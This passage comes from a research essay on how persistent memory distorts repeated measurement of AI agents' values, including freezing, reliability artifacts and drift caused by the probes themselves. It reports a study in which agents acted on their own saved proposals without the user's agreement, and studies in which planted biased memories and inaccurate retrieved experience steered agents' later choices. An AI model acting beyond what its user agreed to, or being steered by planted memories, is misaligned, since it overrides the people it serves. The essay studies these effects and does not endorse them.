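The agents decided what to save, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. A model that finds a claim plausible is more likely both to save it and to repeat it unprompted. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap narrowed only to 28.4 points, which suggests that the choice of tasks explains little of it.

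In an experiment on prevention, they told one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims. Under Hermes, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. If the instruction had worked only by preventing saves, each prevented save would have had to lower reliance by about 70 percentage points (6.0 divided by 0.086), far more than the difference in reliance between runs with and without a saved claim. The instruction must have had another effect too, possibly through the wording of the remaining notes, which less often presented the claim as settled.

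Newer models relied on the claims less overall. Under Hermes, the rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But in the four model families that Mao and colleagues compared over time, the latest generation still relied on the claim more often when it had saved the claim (40.8% of runs) than when it had not (16.8%).

Dabas and colleagues, who found that remembered preferences shifted the settings agents chose for their tools, used a design that avoids the problem of self-selected notes. They ran each of 105 professional tasks under three conditions: no memory, neutral memories, and memories that showed a bias such as impatience. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length, format and detail. The condition without memory set the baseline, and the researchers then counted how many critical settings moved from it towards a worse value. If $r_n$ is the share that moved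 with neutral memories and $r_b$ the share that moved with biased ones, the effect of the bias is

$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Any added text might change an agent's choices, so the researchers needed neutral memories to tell the effect of an impatient user's memories from the effect of having any memories.

The effects they found, between 0.33 and 0.78, are a worst case because an automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximize the shift in GPT-5.2. Some memories may also have shared words with the tool settings. To check, the researchers gave each task biased memories written for a different task, with no words in common. The effect kept 85% of its size in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4, so part of it came from matching words. A repeated value question matches its saved answer far more closely than these memories matched the tools.

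Memory systems also removed the context that would have helped a model ignore the preferences. Dabas and colleagues introduced the preferences through conversation and let three memory systems decide what to store. The systems often turned a habit from the user's private life into a general instruction. In the same way, a memory system could turn the assistant's remark about one colleague's afternoon into a policy on promises.

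Records of past tasks can mislead agents too. According to Choi and colleagues, a 2026 study by Zidi Xiong and others showed that when agents repeat past experience they have retrieved, inaccuracies in it spread to later tasks. The study's title calls this repetition experience-following behaviour.

### The form in which the answer returns

In the ownership control by Kumaran and colleagues, a visible answer lost its influence once the experimenters credited it to another model. If the same holds for saved text, the form in which the January answer returns should affect how strongly it influences the June one. The assistant could read any of the following:

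| Form | What the agent reads in June | What the ownership finding predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier turn | The January question, with "2" as its reply | A strong pull towards 2 |
| A note to itself | "Asked about promises. I would keep my word unless someone stood to be badly hurt." | A strong pull, if the model takes "I" to mean itself |
| A line without an author | "Promises matter unless someone would be badly hurt." | A weaker pull |
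| A fact in the user's profile | "User believes promises should be kept." | No pull from ownership, but some pressure to agree with the user |

The last form could keep an answer stable for a reason unrelated to the agent's consistency. The assistant might answer 2 in June because it defers to a view wrongly recorded in its memory as the user's. Chen and colleagues' audit makes this a practical concern.

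None of the studies discussed here has tested the prediction by returning the same answer from saved memory in different forms. Nikeghbal and colleagues came closest when they labelled an argument as the model's own work from an earlier session, but they pasted the text into the conversation instead of using a memory system. Mao and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a note's status matters. Later answers sided with a claim most often when the note presented it as a settled fact or preference. Telling MiniMax-M3 to treat every note as unverified lowered its reliance on claims from 36.3% to 27.8% under Hermes when the later questions stayed in the same domain, though the instruction may also have made the model more sceptical in general.

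The studies differ in what came back to the agent and in what the researchers then measured. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, are the only ones who returned a model's own judgements on questions without a right answer, and they did so without saved memory:

| Study | Text that came back | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
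| Mao and colleagues | Users' claims, saved by the agent | Whether later answers relied on the claim |
| Chen and colleagues | The agent's own proposals, saved by the agent | Whether the agent acted without the user's agreement |
| Choi and colleagues | The agent's summary of its surroundings | Whether false facts persisted |
| Dabas and colleagues | Users' preferences, planted or saved | Tool settings |
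| Lee and Park | The model's previous decision, placed in its context | Whether the model changed its decision |

Lee and Park wrote eight Korean-language dilemmas from student life, including ethical conflicts and the division of scarce resources. Each model sorted the information in a dilemma into facts, inferences and emotional signals, then chose an action. Lee and Park included this output in the context of a second turn and recorded whether the model changed its choice. Each model faced every dilemma ten times.

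Among 19 older models, the rate of changed decisions ranged from 1% to 85%. Among 12 newer models, released up to early 2026, six never changed a decision and the average rate was 6.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its decision 64.4% of the time, while the other eleven averaged about 2%.

Lee and Park emphasise that the newer models changed their decisions 38.5% of the time when they used the same structured format but could not see their earlier output. This suggests that seeing it cut the rate by 82%. But models that answered in ordinary prose changed their decisions only 8.0% of the time, so the format may have caused most of the instability that the earlier output removed. One of the two has filed patent applications on parts of the method and so has an interest in the larger figure.

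The labels around a decision also seemed to matter. When they were for details such as time, place and participants instead of facts, inferences and emotions, the rate rose to 41.9%. With meaningless symbols as labels, it was 11.6%. Lee and Park suspect that the model treats details of time and place as a new situation that calls for a new decision, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a dated note such as "January, asked by a researcher about promises" might make an agent more likely to reconsider than an undated one.

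They also suggest why some models reconsider a decision they can see. A model that reasons at length may treat its earlier output as a new problem, and training that rewards improved answers may encourage it to revise. So if a memory system accurately returned the January answer, an assistant built on one model could repeat the 2, while an assistant built on another could take the note as a reason to think about promises again.

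## When recalled answers make values look more stable than they are

The office assistant's January note can keep its June answer at 2 even if its work in between has changed what it would otherwise say. This error is called freezing. An agent's scores are frozen to some degree if they vary less between waves than its memory-free answers would, and if the difference disappears when a researcher deletes only the earlier answers from its memory. The definition includes the deletion because scores can also stay level when the agent's values have not changed or when the questionnaire is too coarse to detect a change.

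When an agent repeats answers it remembers, measurements miss any drift in its values between rounds. They also miss noise, so an agent whose answers would otherwise vary a lot from one run to the next can appear to have firm views.

### A simple model

A short calculation gives an idea of how much freezing can hide. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real agent. In each wave, a researcher asks many agents of the same kind whether they would keep a small promise that inconveniences a colleague. With probability $c$, the carry rate, an agent repeats its answer from the previous wave. Otherwise it answers afresh, and says "Yes" with its memory-free probability $p_t$. If $x_t$ is 1 when the answer in wave $t$ is "Yes" and 0 when it is "No", the expected answer is

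$$E[x_t \mid x_{t-1}] = c\,x_{t-1} + (1-c)\,p_t$$

Averaging over all the agents, each with its own earlier answer, gives the expected share of "Yes" answers in each wave:

$$m_t = c\,m_{t-1} + (1-c)\,p_t$$

In the first wave the agents have nothing to recall, so $m_1 = p_1$. In this example, the carry rate is 0.75, and events at work lower the memory-free probability from 0.80 to 0.40 between the first and second waves.

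| Wave | Memory-free probability | Expected score | Share of the fall that the score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.569 | 58% |

The second score is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70, so the first retest reflects a quarter of the change. After $k$ retests at carry rate $c$, the scores reflect $1 - c^k$ of the change. At this carry rate, reaching 90% takes eight retests, or two years if the researcher asks every three months.

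The scores also misrepresent how the value changed. It appears to erode steadily over three waves, although it fell once and then stayed the same. The scores distort temporary changes too. If the memory-free probability falls to 0.40 for the second wave only and then returns to 0.80, the scores are 0.80, 0.70, 0.725 and 0.744. They show only a quarter of the drop and are still below 0.80 two waves after the dip.

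These figures are averages over many agents with different notes. A researcher who follows a single assistant has only one note, and asking many copies of that assistant does not help, because they all read the same note. In January, fresh copies would have answered "Yes" 80% of the time. If the recorded January answer was "Yes", copies in the second wave will answer "Yes" with probability 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.85, so the value appears slightly stronger even though the memory-free probability has halved to 40%. If the recorded answer was "No", they will answer "Yes" only 10% of the time, and the fall looks almost twice as large as it is.

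The carry rate of $c = 0.75$ is a guess. When the memory-free probability is steady, the model implies that agents who recall their answers change them $1 - c$ times as often as agents who don't, so comparing the two rates gives an estimate of $c$. GPT-4o's answers to the latitude questions with neutral advice, compared with its earlier answer shown and hidden, would put $c$ at 0.98. For Lee and Park's dilemmas, $c$ would be 0.82 if the fair comparison is with models that used the same structured format, and 0.14 if it is with models that answered in prose. Nobody has measured $c$ for answers about values that an agent saved and read back months later.

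The distortion also depends on how often the agent finds its old answer. Hermes searched its old conversations in at most a fifth of Chen and colleagues' tests. If an agent recalls its last answer one time in five, and repeats it in three-quarters of those cases, the effective carry rate is 0.15. The second wave in the example would then measure 0.46, which is close to the true value.

On a scale with more than two points, an earlier answer might pull the new one part of the way without replacing it. If an agent has a 2 in its notes and its answers would average 4 without them, its average will be 2.5 whether it repeats the 2 three-quarters of the time or always moves three-quarters of the way towards the 2. In the first case most answers are 2 and the rest are scattered around 4, while in the second nearly all are 2 or 3. A researcher who records only the average can't tell these cases apart.

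### Why a reliability check would reward the error

Psychologists usually check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice and seeing whether the results agree. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies this standard to language models, listing test-retest consistency among the requirements of a reliable measurement. Testers can wait some weeks in the hope that people will forget their answers, but an agent that keeps a file of notes may still be able to look up all of its answers after that time.

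The chance that an agent gives the same answer in two successive waves is

$$A = c + (1-c)\big[p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\big]$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its memory-free probabilities in the two waves. When both are 0.80, an agent without memory agrees with itself 68% of the time, and an agent with a carry rate of 0.75 does so 92% of the time. The gain comes entirely from the notes, as the memory-free answers are just as noisy as before.

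Worse, an agent that has changed can show higher agreement than one that hasn't. If the memory-free probability falls from 0.80 to 0.40, agreement without memory drops to 44%, but with the carry rate of 0.75 it is 86%. The agent with notes therefore looks much more reliable than the unchanged agent without them, even though its view has moved a long way. A researcher who drops the probes with poor agreement would keep those on which the agent recalls its answers best. Likewise, a developer who compared two memory systems on the consistency of an agent's values would tend to prefer the one that returned old answers more often.

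Lin's workflow does include a safeguard, an instruction to deal explicitly with observations that depend on each other, as recalled answers clearly do. If the memory-free probability is steady and the carry rate is 0.75, a long series of waves in the model contains about a seventh as much information as the same number of independent answers. A researcher who treated the waves as independent would claim far too much precision.

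Memory-free testing has critics as well. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for personality tests, objects that the usual method puts each question to a model in isolation, when chatbots and tutors work in long conversations. It therefore keeps the earlier questions and answers in view:

$$r_t = f(q_t, H_{t-1})$$

The response to question $q_t$ is $r_t$, and $H_{t-1}$ is the list of all previous questions and responses. Including $H_{t-1}$ when measuring an agent's values is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the agent will say to its users, because they meet the agent with its history. But the resulting scores are a poor guide to whether the agent has changed, because the history contributes to the score in every wave.

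Conversation history does not always make answers more stable. Tommaso Tosato and colleagues reported in 2025 that including it could make models' personality scores more variable. Coupling may be one reason, since answers to other questions can push the next answer in either direction. Freezing, by contrast, requires the agent to recall its answer to the same question.

### How much answers vary without memory

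A figure such as 92% means little without knowing how often the same agent would agree with itself if it didn't remember its earlier answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) provide a rough baseline in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the items from 45 questionnaires written for people. They sent each item in a separate request, so no model could see its other answers. The sampling temperature was 1.0.

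Three items happened to appear twice with identical prompts. Of the 150 possible pairs of answers, 139 were usable, and the two answers matched in 70.5% of them. An agent choosing between two answers would match itself that often if it picked one of them with a fixed probability of 0.82, so the 0.80 in the illustration is plausible. But there are only three items, all from anxiety questionnaires with four possible answers, and the 70.5% combines models that always repeated their answers with models that seldom did. Answers to questions about values could be more or less consistent.

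Averages were much steadier than single answers. Another 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same answer scale. When Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers to these items separately for each questionnaire, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915 across the models. Researchers can therefore reduce memory-free noise by asking more questions, but this doesn't reduce freezing if the agent has a saved answer to each one.

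A model's answers can be stable even when it can't recall earlier ones. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller et al., 2026) had six models play patients from published case reports and fill in a standard eating-disorder questionnaire. It ran each combination of model, patient and prompt about 50 times in separate conversations. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, every run gave the same score. The simulated patients' scores were often wrong, though. One real patient had scored 2.64 on a scale from 0 to 6, while the models playing her averaged between 4.08 and 5.37. Neither memory nor accuracy explains this stability. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that any eating disorder brings extreme worry about weight and shape.

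Sampling at temperature 0 can also hide drift, even without memory. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a model's answers hardly vary between tests at this setting, which amounts to greedy decoding. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the most probable answer is still "Yes", and the researcher sees no change. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of freezing unless the researcher has also measured agreement without memory at the same temperature.

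Some benchmarks treat agreement as an ability. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 models on what they call awareness, and one of their tests concerns the stability of a model's self-image. It puts each question, such as which flavour of ice cream the model likes best, ten times. The score for a question is Simpson's index,

$$\sum_m p_m^2$$

where $p_m$ is the share of the ten replies that gave answer $m$. Ten identical replies score 1, eight of one flavour and two of another score 0.68, and ten different flavours score 0.10. Higher scores count as better self-awareness. A model that could see its earlier replies could score 1 by copying the first, however arbitrary that was. The index measures memory-free noise only if the model answers each of the ten times in a fresh context.

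Two studies of models that are now old found them less stable than people. None of the models that Kovač and colleagues tested on Schwartz's values was as stable as people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave personality scales repeatedly to models and to people, and the models' scores varied significantly more. If a newer agent with memory matched human stability, it would still be unclear whether its values had become more settled or its notes had improved.

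### Steady self-reports, changing conduct

One way to notice freezing is to compare what an agent reports about itself with what it does. If its self-report scores stay the same while its behavior changes, memory may be the cause, though other causes are possible.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in *Stable Personas*. They told seven models to play an adult with strong, moderate or few symptoms of ADHD, and ran a control with no such instruction. Each model then talked about a typical workday for 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model rated itself on a 12-item ADHD scale that runs from 0 to 36. Three of the models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) also rated each conversation so far on the observer version of the scale, without seeing the description of the person the speaker was playing.

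| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Few symptoms | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

The gap was widest for GPT-5.1 playing someone with strong symptoms. Its self-report rose by 0.2 while the observers' rating fell by 5.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the observers' rating fell by only 1.6.

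At each checkpoint the observers rated all the turns so far, so the table probably understates the fading. If they weighted every turn equally, their ratings of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 for strong symptoms at the three checkpoints imply a rating of about 11.4 for the last six turns alone. But the conversation may have moved on to subjects that gave symptoms less chance to show, and the observers agreed with each other less as the conversations grew longer. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention the change of subject and also suggest that language models may judge long texts differently from short ones.

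The study can't establish that the self-reports stayed level because models repeated their earlier answers. The paper doesn't state whether a model's answers from turn 6 were still in its context at turns 12 and 18, but it does state that the description of the person the model was playing was there every time. A model that reads "You frequently struggle to maintain attention" just before rating its own attention can give the same rating again without remembering the earlier one. In a companion experiment, models filled in the scale only once per conversation, and those playing someone with strong symptoms averaged 29.0, about the same as in the long conversations.

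The control without a persona is more revealing because the models had no description to copy from. Their average self-report moved by just 0.4, but some models shifted more, in opposite directions. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 12.4 to 15.6, and Llama 3.3's fell from 16.3 to 13.8. With about 20 conversations per model, some of that may be chance. But if the models could see their earlier ratings, those ratings did not keep these two models' answers very stable.

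The breakdown of the variation is weak evidence the other way. Across all the long conversations, differences between conversations accounted for 5.5% of the variation in self-reports, and differences between repeated reports within a conversation accounted for 2.6%. A model's ratings therefore varied less within a conversation than between conversations, as they would if it were carrying earlier ratings forward. But within a conversation the model also had the same account of its workday in view, and the 5.5% includes differences in how each model plays each person.

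Haase and colleagues used a similar design with the simulated eating-disorder patients, and this time the self-reports changed. Five models answered nine questions from a scripted interviewer and filled in the questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth. The average score rose in four of the five, by 0.08 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-OSS's average fell by 0.09, which could be chance. Most of the rise came from questions about restricting food, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's score went up by 0.74. Scores for worry about weight had little room to rise because they were already close to the maximum.

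The models filled in the questionnaires in the same conversation as the interview, so their earlier answers may well have been visible to them, though the paper doesn't say so. If they were, the scores rose anyway. This is compatible with the carry-rate model, which predicts a smaller change instead of no change. Without a version of the interview that left out the earlier questionnaires, we can't tell how much larger the rise would have been. The observers, who this time rated each block of three questions separately, gave ratings that rose along with the self-reports for Gemini and DeepSeek but fell for GPT-5.4, even though its self-reports rose.

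An agent's self-reports can also stay the same because it has learned to describe itself in a fixed way. In another control, Haase and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the questions about food without assigning it a persona. It scored itself exactly 0 in 47 of 50 runs and explained that it has no body. It then wrote a sample first-person response about guilt after overeating, and observers rated the writer of these responses 1.89 on average. An agent like this will pass any retest, with or without notes, regardless of how it behaves between tests.

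So a gap between self-report and conduct shows that something is keeping the self-report in place, but doesn't identify the cause. For the office assistant, the candidates are its January answer, a standing instruction such as "You are discreet", and a trained habit of describing itself as discreet. Deleting the answer from its notes would test only the first. Conduct is also an imperfect comparison, because the assistant reads the same notes before it deals with its colleagues. Whether a remembered "I keep my word" counts as one of its values is a separate question.

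### Reminding people of their last answer

Survey researchers have long faced a version of this problem. Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, and if interviewers don't use the earlier answers, the data contain many changes that never happened. Someone who called herself an office manager last year calls herself an administrator this year, and is recorded as having changed occupation. One remedy is dependent interviewing, in which the interviewer uses the previous answer. Since 1994, for example, interviewers for the American Current Population Survey have mentioned the employer a person named the month before and asked whether the person still works there and whether their duties have changed.

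The reminder removes false changes, but it also makes it easy to say "yes, the same" when something has changed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 workers change occupation between two interviews, and that independent questioning also produces a false change for 10% of the other 980. The survey would report 118 changes, nearly six times the true number. Now suppose that a reminder cuts the false changes to 5, but also leads 5 of the 20 workers who changed occupation to say that nothing is different. The survey would report the correct total of 20 changes, but 5 of those would be false and 5 real changes would be missing.

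This trade-off is usually worthwhile for occupations, because false changes would otherwise outnumber the real ones. It is worse for tracking drift in an agent's values, where missing a real change is the more serious error. Researchers can also reduce false change in an agent by asking fifty copies the same question and averaging the answers, which a survey can't do with a person.

A gentler method is to ask the question afresh and mention the previous answer only if the new one differs. People then give their first reply without being reminded of the old one, and the interviewer can clear up accidental differences. This is risky with a language model, because models often switch to an answer that someone else mentions. If a model's answer had really changed from 2 to 4, telling it "You said 2 last time" could make it go back to 2, so a check meant to remove false changes would hide a real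 one.

When researchers survey people, they decide whether to remind them of their earlier answers, and they know who got the reminder. With an agent that has memory, they don't control whether it sees its earlier answers. The agent may retrieve an answer in one wave and fail to find it in the next, and unless the researchers log what it retrieved, the two waves will look as if they used the same method.

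## When measuring values changes them

In the quieter version of the office assistant's year, nothing at work affected its view of promises. Its answer still moved from 2 in January to 1 in June, because for five months it had been reading a note that it wrote after the January question. The case for expecting such measurement-induced drift in real agents has four premises:

1. A value probe leaves a record in the agent's memory.
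2. The agent reads that record later.
3. The record changes the agent's later answers or conduct.
4. These changes add up over many waves and look like drift.

If any of these is false for a particular agent, testing that agent will not make it drift. Researchers have good evidence that text in a model's context changes its answers, but almost none about how repeated testing affects an agent over months.

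### Whether a record exists and comes back

Researchers who test language models often keep them from seeing their earlier answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) repeats a battery of psychological tests in Chinese and English with memory switched off wherever the service allows it, so no run receives anything from the one before. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) withholds only part of the record from its simulated people, who receive a message from their municipality. Each agent answers five questions about the municipality, writes three reactions to the message over a simulated day, and then answers the same questions again. The reactions go into the agent's context, but the questions and ratings don't, so the agent can't compare its second ratings with its first.

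These precautions make the results cleaner, but they also prevent both designs from detecting drift caused by measurement. Deployed agents usually lack such precautions. Whether an agent saves its answer and rereads it depends on its memory software and the form of the probe. A researcher with access to the stored files and the retrieval log can check whether it did.

### From the questionnaire to the next task

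*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether a probe changes behaviour. Eleven models answered questions about a specific behaviour, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in a risk-taking game, and then did the task. Each questionnaire had two versions built around opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The models received no instruction to act as they had said they would.

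When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, models' self-reports correlated with their behavior at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. On a test of implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped responses. In separate conversations, the correlation persisted for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that probes in a shared conversation are not neutral, because a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it.

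The correlations can't separate the effect of a model's answers from the effect of the questions. A questionnaire about careful play brings that topic into the context however the model replies. Either effect would be caused by the measurement, but deleting the answers from an agent's memory would not prevent the change if the saved questions caused it.

An agent with notes falls between the two conditions, because its next task is in a new conversation but its memory may include the questionnaire. Its conduct might then follow its answers, as the models' conduct did in the shared conversation, though Kocielnik and colleagues didn't test this. They also gave the models a general personality questionnaire, whose scores had almost no relation to conduct even in the same conversation. Asking an assistant whether it intends to keep a particular kind of promise may therefore influence its work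 more than asking whether it is conscientious. Specific questions also predict conduct best, so researchers can't simply avoid them.

Even a question unrelated to its values can change a model's internal state, at least briefly. In *Don't Ask*, asking a model about the length of its last response shifted readings of its internal activity as much as asking it to rate its own happiness. The median correlation between readings from consecutive turns was normally 0.50 but fell to 0.12 after the request for a rating. The experimenters removed each question and its answer before the conversation continued, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts.

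### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

People often change their views to match what they have done, because of a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), gives the example of smokers who learn that smoking is harmful and, instead of stopping, find fault with the evidence or think of a grandmother who smoked until she was 90. Experimenters produce a similar conflict by asking people to write an essay against their own opinion. The writers' opinions then tend to move towards the essay, especially if they believe they chose to write it.

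*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tested this with GPT-4o. In the first study, the model wrote 50 positive and 50 negative essays about Vladimir Putin, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. The prompt said the model could choose which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. The experimenters then announced an unrelated task, told the model to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Measured in standard deviations, the combined ratings averaged 1.04 after positive essays, 0.00 after control essays and −1.03 after negative essays.

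A second study with 900 conversations added a condition in which the prompt ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. These are the average ratings:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the control, the positive essay raised the rating by 0.95 when the prompt ordered it and by 1.24 when the prompt offered a choice. The negative essay lowered the rating by 0.81 and 1.09, respectively. Most of the shift therefore happened without a choice, and offering one made it about a third larger. Adjusting for essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, barely changed the effect of choice.

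Lehr and colleagues call the effects far larger than those in human studies. That comparison is shaky because their measure divides the difference between groups by the spread within each group. Repeated runs of one model probably vary less than people do, which would make the same difference between groups look bigger.

The paper considers the simple explanation that favourable text in the context makes more favourable text likely. Lehr told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, that he had expected only this effect and was surprised by the effect of choice. The paper argues that offering a choice should make no difference to such a mechanism. It infers that GPT-4o has something that works like a sense of self, but does not claim that the model is conscious.

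Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disagreed in a letter to the same journal, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that all text in the context influences a model's output, and that small changes of wording can have large effects that nobody would attribute to a self. They repeated the first study in three ways, each time comparing essays the model wrote with essays the user supplied. The ratings followed the essay regardless of who wrote it.

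In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human and report that new data undermine the letter's evidence. The letter's experiments repeated only the first study, so they don't explain why the shift was larger when the model was offered a choice. The letter's general point about wording could explain this, since "you can freely choose" is also text in the context, but that would need a separate test.

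Both sides accept that an essay in the context moved GPT-4o's ratings, and that an instruction to ignore the essay did not prevent this. For measurement-induced drift, that finding matters more than the dispute. But in the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, an earlier answer no longer had an influence once the experimenters attributed it to another model. This may be because an essay contains arguments and praise, which can influence a reader whoever wrote them, while the answer "b" shows only that someone chose it. If so, a saved explanation could change an agent's view even after its memory no longer records who wrote the explanation, but a saved score probably could not.

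These experiments tested one model from 2024, within single conversations. Speaking to Dolan, Lehr left open how consistently the result would replicate and whether other models would show it.

### Whether small changes accumulate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how far answers move as ordinary activity fills the context. They recorded a model's answer to a question, had it debate, face persuasion, read or do web research, and then asked again. The questions for debate and persuasion concerned moral dilemmas and safety, and those for reading and research concerned politics. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side, and another language model judged which side each choice favoured. These are some of the percentages that changed:

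| Model and activity | Stated answers | Tool choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7 | 9.9 |

The figures for debate and persuasion are high partly because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models from different companies often disagreed. The percentages also include some changes that happened by chance, though GPT-5's 1.7% suggests that such changes were rare in its stated answers to the political questions.

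How the shifts grew is more relevant to repeated testing. Under persuasion, stated answers moved in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while tool choices kept changing over the ten rounds. A researcher who relied on questionnaires could conclude that an agent had stopped changing while its behaviour was still shifting. When agents read conservative works, longer readings generally produced larger shifts, up to the longest readings of 80,000 tokens. A saved answer to a value probe is only a few words long, so if length matters this much, an agent's ordinary work should usually influence it more than the probes do. But the saved answer may have more influence than its length suggests, because it concerns exactly the question that the researcher will ask again.

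Changes can also happen inside the model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied mainly Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a classifier to the model's internal activity so that it could tell true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They then measured how well it still did so as a conversation went on:

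$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the classifier's score for an answer, $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. A positive margin means true answers score higher. In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and in another in which it came to describe itself as a god, the margin became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, so false answers scored higher than true ones. For general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, the margin stayed roughly the same.

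The model didn't have to take part in the conversation for this to happen. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect, though a science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker one. In a simpler test, a classifier for ethical answers also inverted when the experimenters told the model that it was "opposite day".

These were extreme conversations, so the result doesn't show that a questionnaire would have the same effect. But it does weaken the case for reading an agent's values from its internal activity as a way to avoid changing them by asking questions. A classifier fitted in an empty context may give the opposite reading after a long conversation, and a researcher could mistake that for a change of values.

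No study appears to have tested, in one agent, whether a value probe leaves a saved record that changes conduct in later sessions and produces a trend across waves. Mao and colleagues followed saved text into a new session, but the text contained users' claims rather than answers to a value probe. Kocielnik and colleagues linked a questionnaire to conduct, but only within one conversation. Geng and colleagues measured shifts caused by debate and reading, not by earlier probes.

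### Drift without a cause in the world

The Pólya urn is a simple model of how probes alone could cause drift in an agent. The urn contains balls of two colours, and each ball stands for an answer. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so each draw makes that colour more likely next time. The model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment.

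Suppose an agent has a 0.60 probability of answering "Yes" when a researcher asks whether it would keep a small promise. This starting tendency has a weight of 2, so it counts as much as two remembered answers, and each remembered answer adds a weight of 1. After $n$ waves with $y$ "Yes" answers, the probability of another "Yes" is

$$p_n = \frac{2 \times 0.60 + y}{2 + n}$$

The probability rises to 2.2/3 = 0.733 if the first answer is "Yes" and falls to 1.2/3 = 0.40 if it is "No". Asking a single question therefore changes the agent's position, whichever answer it gives.

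Now suppose a company deploys many copies of this agent, each with its own memory. After the first wave, 60% of them have moved up by 0.133 and 40% have moved down by 0.20, so the average is still 0.60. After the second wave, the copies are in three groups:

| Remembered answers | Share of copies | Probability of "Yes" next time |
|---|---|---|
| Two "Yes" | 44% | 0.80 |
| One of each | 32% | 0.55 |
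| Two "No" | 24% | 0.30 |

The average of these is again 0.60, and it stays there however long the testing continues. But the copies keep moving apart. The standard deviation of their probabilities is 0.16 after one wave and 0.23 after four, and it approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{2 + 1}} \approx 0.28$$

In the long run, each copy's chance of answering "Yes" settles near its own value, and about 36% of the copies end up more likely to answer "No" than "Yes". The 2 in the formula is the weight of the starting tendency. If the weight were 20, the spread among copies would approach only 0.11, because each remembered answer would count for much less.

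Two researchers could therefore test the same kind of agent and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the first follows a single assistant that happened to answer "No" in January. To reduce noise, this researcher asks the question of fifty temporary copies before that answer and fifty more in June, all with the assistant's notes. The share of "Yes" answers should fall from about 60% to about 40%, a drop of roughly twice the standard error of the difference. The researcher would record drift and might wrongly look for its cause in the five months of work between the tests.

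The second researcher follows 200 assistants with separate memories and compares averages. After four waves, the average should almost always be between 0.57 and 0.63, so this researcher would report no drift. Both results would be correct, because the single assistant did change while the population average did not. The second researcher could detect the effect only by measuring how far apart the assistants had moved.

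The changes cancel only if each assistant has its own memory. If all 200 assistants read the same file of notes, a single random "No" in that file would lower all of them to 0.40, and the average would fall too.

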